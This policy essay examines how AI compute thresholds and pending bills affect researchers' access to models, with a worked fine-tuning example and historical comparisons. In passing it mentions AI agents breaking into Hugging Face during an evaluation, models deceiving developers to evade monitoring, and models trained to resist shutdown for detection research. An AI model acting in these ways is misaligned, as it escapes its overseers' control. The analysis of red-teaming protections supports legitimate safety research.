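A threshold covers researchers directly if their own work crosses it. Few universities can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, but many can afford to fine-tune one that a company has already trained. So it matters a great deal to academics whether the law adds the company's training operations to their own.

Thresholds can also reduce researchers' access to open-weight models. Someone who has a model's weights can examine its internal calculations, retrain it, remove its safeguards, or repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. A researcher who can only send requests to a company's server can do little of this, and the company may change or retire the model halfway through a study. Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Risk Evaluation Act counts the release of an open-source system as deployment, so a developer that published a covered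 model's weights without taking part in government testing would face the bill's daily fines. A company that gives its weights away has less revenue to cover compliance than one that sells access, and it may stop releasing them. Researchers would then have to study older American models or newer foreign ones, and their findings might not apply to the products Americans use.

It may be reasonable for researchers to lose access to a model's weights if the model can help someone build a weapon, but that loss has no benefit if the threshold covers a harmless model.

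A third problem is tighter access terms. Developers who must answer to the government for misuse have a reason to watch their users more closely. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison sends much the same requests as someone who wants to make one, and an automated filter can't easily tell them apart. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that companies' terms of service and enforcement made some researchers fear account suspension or legal action. The paper considered the companies' own researcher access programs a poor substitute because they had too little money, admitted too narrow a group and were not independent of the companies' interests.

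Limits on foreign nationals would hurt universities more than most companies, since students on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science. The order against Fable exempted citizens and permanent residents but not these students. Export rules don't restrict published results of fundamental research, but they still apply to controlled technology supplied for that research. A professor could therefore be allowed to publish a study of a controlled model but not to let students on temporary visas work with the model.

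Finally, vague rules can deter researchers the law doesn't cover. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, reports that these could apply to "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law, as well as to company decision-makers. If an experiment costs $500 in computing and a legal opinion on whether it's allowed costs $20,000, a graduate student will probably choose another topic.

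### How a threshold can help research

The same laws can give researchers information to study. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have to publish a framework explaining which risk thresholds they use, how they test models against them and how they secure unreleased weights. They would also have to publish a justification within 30 days of making a significant change to the framework. Researchers could then compare companies and notice when one had loosened its rules. But the frameworks would still be companies' own accounts, with redactions, and California's experience with xAI suggests that some would be short.

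Incident reports could be more valuable, because outsiders now learn about most failures only if a company chooses to disclose them. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. But the 72-hour reports would go to the Commerce Department, so researchers would benefit only from what officials published or shared.

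The definition of an incident also determines what the data can show. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a security evaluation. It concludes that the EU's definition of a serious incident might not require a report, because "property" there seems to mean physical objects and the agents damaged none. A database built on that definition could therefore omit the break-in. The European Commission has recognized that the definition is poorly suited to frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's term "loss of control" would fit the break-in better, though the bill's list of definitions does not include it.

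Public test facilities would help researchers who can't afford their own. S. 3952, a Senate bill, would write CAISI into law and create federal testbeds and shared datasets, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Most of the program would be voluntary, so companies would not have to put their best models in the testbeds. The bill's research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside the government could also keep some foreign researchers out.

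Audits would bring money to safety research. The FRONTIER Act requires auditors to have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. It also lets the licensed organizations that assess very large developers use subcontractors, so a university laboratory could do part of an assessment without becoming an auditing firm. According to Congress Docket's summary, the Energy Department's tests under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would include independent third-party assessments where feasible.

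Paid audits differ from independent research, however, because auditors usually examine what the law requires and keep much of the result confidential, while academics can choose awkward questions and publish the answers. If 200 people outside the developers can test frontier models competently and audits occupy 60 of them, independent research loses 30 percent of its skilled labor until someone trains replacements. The FRONTIER Act's rules on conflicts of interest are sensible, but they may force a nonprofit to choose between audit work and donations from people in the AI industry.

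### A university fine-tunes an open model

A cheap academic project shows how much the wording of a threshold matters. In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Suppose a university group fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of harmless text to see whether this weakens the model's safeguards.

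The group needs 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 10^8 operations by the usual rule of thumb, or about 2.4 × 10^20, which is roughly 1/156,000 of what Meta used. At the illustrative price of $210 million for 10^26 operations, this would cost about $510.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would almost certainly stop the project during its pause. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's threshold for an advanced system as 10^25 operations. The Standard reports that under the House bill, covered systems "could not be trained, modified or fine-tuned" until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Meta's training run puts Llama above the threshold, so the ban on fine-tuning it would apply to anyone, however little computing they use. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes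 penalties for "any person or entity" and mentions no exemption for research.

The word "modified" is less clear. Asking Llama questions doesn't change the model, so the group could presumably keep doing that. But researchers also compress models to fit on cheaper chips, delete parts of them to see what those parts do, or connect them to software tools. Some of these techniques change the weights permanently, some change the calculations only while the model runs, and some change neither, but a cautious university lawyer might forbid them all.

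It isn't clear what would happen after the pause either. Stan reports that companies would then need a charter to develop or sell advanced systems. A university might not count as a company, so it might not need a charter, or might be unable to get one. The department's secretary would adjust the compute threshold every year, and raising it above 3.8 × 10^25 would free the project. The group would have to wait for that, and the department doesn't exist yet.

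Supporters of the pause could reply that it would give safety researchers time to study existing models without falling further behind new ones. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, supports the bill, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The argument about time is persuasive for research that only requires asking a model questions, but much of the most useful work requires changing the model. For example, researchers sometimes train a model to resist shutdown so that they can test ways of detecting the behavior. An exemption for small fine-tuning projects would let this research continue while preserving most of the pause.

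The FRONTIER Act would not cover the Llama project. The Act's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, and the original training and the fine-tuning together total only about 3.8 × 10^25. An open-weight model that a company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, is a harder case.

The bill counts the computing used in the original run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification the developer applies", so the fine-tuned model is a frontier model if it is still general-purpose. But a frontier developer is an entity that has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" using enough computing power to meet the threshold. It is unclear whether the university fits this definition. Fine-tuning is training, and the bill adds the operations together, but the university itself used only about a millionth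 of the required computing.

The definition also refers to specifications in "subsection (l)", which doesn't exist because the bill's definitions are numbered, not lettered. The reference fairly clearly means the twelfth definition, for frontier models, since l is the twelfth letter and the other lettered references match in the same way. Congress could easily correct this, but it still needs to decide whose computing counts.

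Under the bill, the university would "deploy" the model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Keeping the model in the laboratory is not deployment. Sharing it with another university to check the results probably isn't either, because the bill excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". Uploading the weights to a public website is harder to classify, because some people would download them to evaluate the model and others to build a product, and the bill doesn't specify whose purpose counts.

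| Original training of the open model | Ban Act's pause | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 operations | Fine-tuning prohibited | Not a frontier model |
| 9.95 × 10^25, with fine-tuning that adds 1 percent | Fine-tuning prohibited | Just becomes a frontier model |
| 2 × 10^26 | Fine-tuning prohibited | A frontier model; unclear whether the university is a frontier developer |

Even on the broad reading, the university would stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. Most research universities take in more than $50 million over three years, but none is likely to spend $1 billion on AI development. The university's main duties would be model reports and incident reports. Commerce estimated that its 2024 proposal would take each company 333 hours. If the university's reports took as long, a researcher would spend two months on them for a $510 experiment. A short form for fine-tuned models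 could reduce that to an afternoon.

A university may also be unable to find out whether its project is covered. In the second row, it would need to know the original training compute to within about half a percent, while outside estimates are typically off by a factor of about two. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 avoid most of this problem by advising that someone who modifies a general-purpose model should normally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or $27 million at the illustrative price. A similar rule in a federal bill would exempt almost every academic project and still cover a company that substantially retrained someone else's model.

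The Ban Act will expire with this Congress in January, but the question of a pause is likely to return. The Standard reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the Act's original sponsors, wants a pause to top the Democratic agenda from the first day of the next Congress.

### Exemptions and safe harbors

New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. This exemption is easy to apply because anyone can look up whether a university is accredited, but it leaves out researchers who work alone and nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. That may not matter in New York, where the law targets large developers and METR is far smaller. The same exemption in the Ban Act would matter a lot, because it would let a university continue fine-tuning while METR had to stop.

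A company could exploit a university exemption by paying a campus laboratory to train a model and then taking over the model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by treating whoever acquired full rights to a model as its developer. But a company might still get most of what it wanted by licensing the model and leaving the university some of the rights. Lawmakers could close that gap by ending the exemption as soon as anyone uses the model commercially.

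The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, whoever develops them. METR could therefore qualify as easily as a university, at least when it isn't selling a service. But academics who hope to found a company may struggle to meet the "sole purpose" condition, and publishing a model's weights may end the exemption because other people can then use them for anything.

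The larger danger with a purpose exemption is that frontier developers could use it, since they do research too. A company could run a very capable model internally for months, call the work research and avoid any duty until it had a product. That period matters most for risks such as loss of control. An American version would need to exclude models above some level of capability, or developers above some level of spending.

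An exemption for small developers would cover universities, nonprofits and most startups, regardless of what type of organization they are. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers work roughly this way. But the exemption only removes duties, and researchers who want to test a company's closed model usually have none. They need access to the model and protection from punishment for what the tests involve. A company could also easily make itself look small by splitting into subsidiaries, which is why the FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates.

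Safe harbors are meant to protect researchers from being punished for testing AI models. In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer two kinds. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who tested its models in good faith and disclosed their findings responsibly. Under a technical safe harbor, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for this testing, or at least to let them appeal. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, so that companies would not choose who evaluates them.

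*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for researchers to report AI flaws, disclosure programs at each company modeled on the bounties that software firms pay for bugs, and a center to pass reports on to everyone affected. The center matters because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models too.

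A company's promise not to sue doesn't protect researchers from any criminal penalties in the Ban Act or in an export order. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring computer-crime charges against good-faith security research, but a later attorney general can change that policy, and a study of whether a chatbot gives racist advice may not count as security research. Only Congress could protect researchers from both lawsuits and prosecution. A safe harbor also doesn't require companies to provide access, so it doesn't help researchers study a model that a company hasn't released.

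Criminals might claim to be good-faith testers when a company catches them. Requiring testers to register beforehand makes this harder, and so does requiring them to report dangerous results privately before publishing. Registration through universities alone would leave out the nonprofits again, so a federal scheme should also let testers register through a sponsor such as CAISI.

A federal law would protect research best by combining these approaches. It could exempt anyone whose own computing is a small fraction of the original training run, whatever their institution, and add a safe harbor for researchers testing models they don't control. For models with a proven dangerous capability, the exemption could require researchers to keep altered weights secure. This would harm science by making their experiments harder for others to repeat, but less than forbidding the experiments would.

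### What happened to pathogen and stem-cell research

Nobody has yet measured how an AI threshold affects research, but there are careful studies of two earlier American restrictions.

After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened control over select agents, a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories had to register, their staff had to pass federal security checks, and nationals of certain countries could no longer handle the agents. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) looked for the effects by comparing published papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus with those on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unlisted bacterium.

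Research on the listed pathogens grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions, and it did not become concentrated in a few large laboratories. But authors entered and left select-agent research faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Papers per million dollars of federal research funding also fell sharply, and Dias and colleagues estimated that the cost of select-agent research had risen two- to fivefold.

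The security laws were probably not the only reason papers per dollar fell. Federal spending on biodefense rose quickly after the anthrax letters, and a field whose funding jumps often produces less per dollar while it builds laboratories and trains people. If funding rises tenfold and the number of papers triples, papers per dollar fall by 70 percent even if regulation has no effect. The estimate of two to five times is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the laws' effect.

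Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The strictest controls applied to those bacteria, so some scientists may have avoided foreign partners even where the law did not require it. If researchers reacted similarly to an AI threshold, it would also affect work on models well below the threshold.

The pathogen laws resemble a rule that makes researchers register before they handle a dangerous model's weights, but they are a poor match for a compute threshold. They listed particular organisms, so a scientist always knew whether the rules applied, and the organisms, unlike model weights, could not be downloaded. AI research is also growing quickly for reasons unrelated to regulation, so the number of papers could keep rising even if a threshold made each one more expensive.

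In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed, though private money could still pay for work on new ones. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured later research by counting the papers that cited the field's founding discoveries. They compared the change in American papers with the change abroad and with research that the policy did not affect. This comparison removes trends common to all countries or to all of biology.

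"Growing Stem Cells," a 2012 study of the 2001 limits on federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research, estimates that American research in the field fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterward. The recovery came mainly from scientists at elite universities and those who worked with partners abroad. Other American scientists had fewer ways around the limits.

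This is the closer parallel to losing open-weight models. If developers stopped publishing weights above some threshold, researchers could keep using older models, as biologists could with the cell lines of 2001. Well-connected researchers would arrange private access to newer models. Suppose independent groups would otherwise publish 200 safety studies of frontier models a year. A shortfall of 35 to 40 percent for two years would mean 140 to 160 fewer studies, and most of the missing studies would have come from less prominent institutions.

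AI research might recover more slowly. The stem-cell policy restricted only federal money, so private donors and state governments could fund the research instead, but private money would not make a forbidden fine-tuning project legal. A two-year setback is also worse in AI because a two-year-old model is far behind the frontier, and studies of it may arrive too late to inform decisions about current models. But an AI restriction with a good research exemption could do much less damage than the stem-cell funding limits did.

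### Access to frontier models in 2026

Outsiders depend on developers' goodwill for most of their access to frontier models. METR could evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI cooperated. Anthropic may have acted responsibly when it halted outside cyber evaluations in the summer, but no evaluator had a right to continue them, even with better precautions.

In the Fable dispute, the government restored access first to selected American companies and federal agencies. An independent university group would presumably have had to wait until Fable returned for everyone. In a future restriction, the government could include accredited laboratories and nonprofit evaluators in the first round of restored access at little extra risk, particularly if they were already registered.

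The dispute may have had a worse effect on incentives. Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak led to Anthropic losing perhaps $280 million in sales. A developer that expects an outside finding to lead to a shutdown has good reason to let fewer outsiders examine its models. A public scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks would reduce this problem, because developers could expect minor findings to have minor consequences.

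Safeguards can also distort research results. Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, and people who study software vulnerabilities are likely to trigger it more often than ordinary programmers. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards block 40 of those 60. An outside evaluator would record 20 percent, while the company's staff, with the safeguards off, would record 60 percent. If the legal capability threshold were 50 percent, the outside evaluator would wrongly report that the model was below it.

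The lower score helps estimate what an ordinary user can do today, but it is a bad guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what anyone could do after the next jailbreak. A law that relies on capability tests should therefore give at least some outside evaluators access to models without their safeguards, under strict security. Such access is riskier than an ordinary account, so it makes sense to limit it to fewer people, but the developer should not choose all of them.

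### Indicators to track

To assess how a threshold affects research, an assessor needs figures from before the rule takes effect. Developers hold most of these figures, so a reporting duty could include a short annual table on researcher access.

| Indicator | What a change could reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Access requests made and granted | Whether developers are closing or opening their models | The rate rises if weak or nervous applicants stop applying |
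| Median time from request to access | Delays from security checks or legal review | It looks short if it leaves out requests still waiting |
| Type of access granted | Whether outsiders can fine-tune models or test them without safeguards | A company may grant deep access only to friendly groups |
| Accounts suspended during research, and appeals won | Whether filters and terms of service block legitimate tests | Researchers who fear suspension never start |
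| Age of the best open-weight model available | Whether researchers are falling behind the frontier | A foreign release can hide a loss of American ones |
| Publications by outside groups, and their cost | Whether independent research is growing or getting harder | Papers appear long after the work, and growth in funding can hide rising costs |
| Share of studies from less prominent institutions, nonprofits and foreign researchers | Who bears the burden | Small numbers vary a lot from year to year |

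The number of requests for access matters as much as the share that succeeds. If 80 of 100 requests succeed before a rule and 18 of 20 succeed afterward, the success rate rises from 80 to 90 percent, but the number of researchers with access falls by more than three-quarters. A yearly survey of researchers, including those who abandoned a project, would help explain why they made fewer requests.

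An assessor also needs comparisons, because AI research changes quickly with or without regulation. The assessor could track studies of models just above and just below the threshold, as Dias and colleagues did with listed and unlisted bacteria, or compare American groups with foreign ones, as Furman and colleagues did. If publications about covered models fell by 30 percent while those about uncovered models rose by 10 percent, the threshold would be a likely cause. If both fell, the assessor should first check whether funding had fallen or developers had closed their models for commercial reasons.
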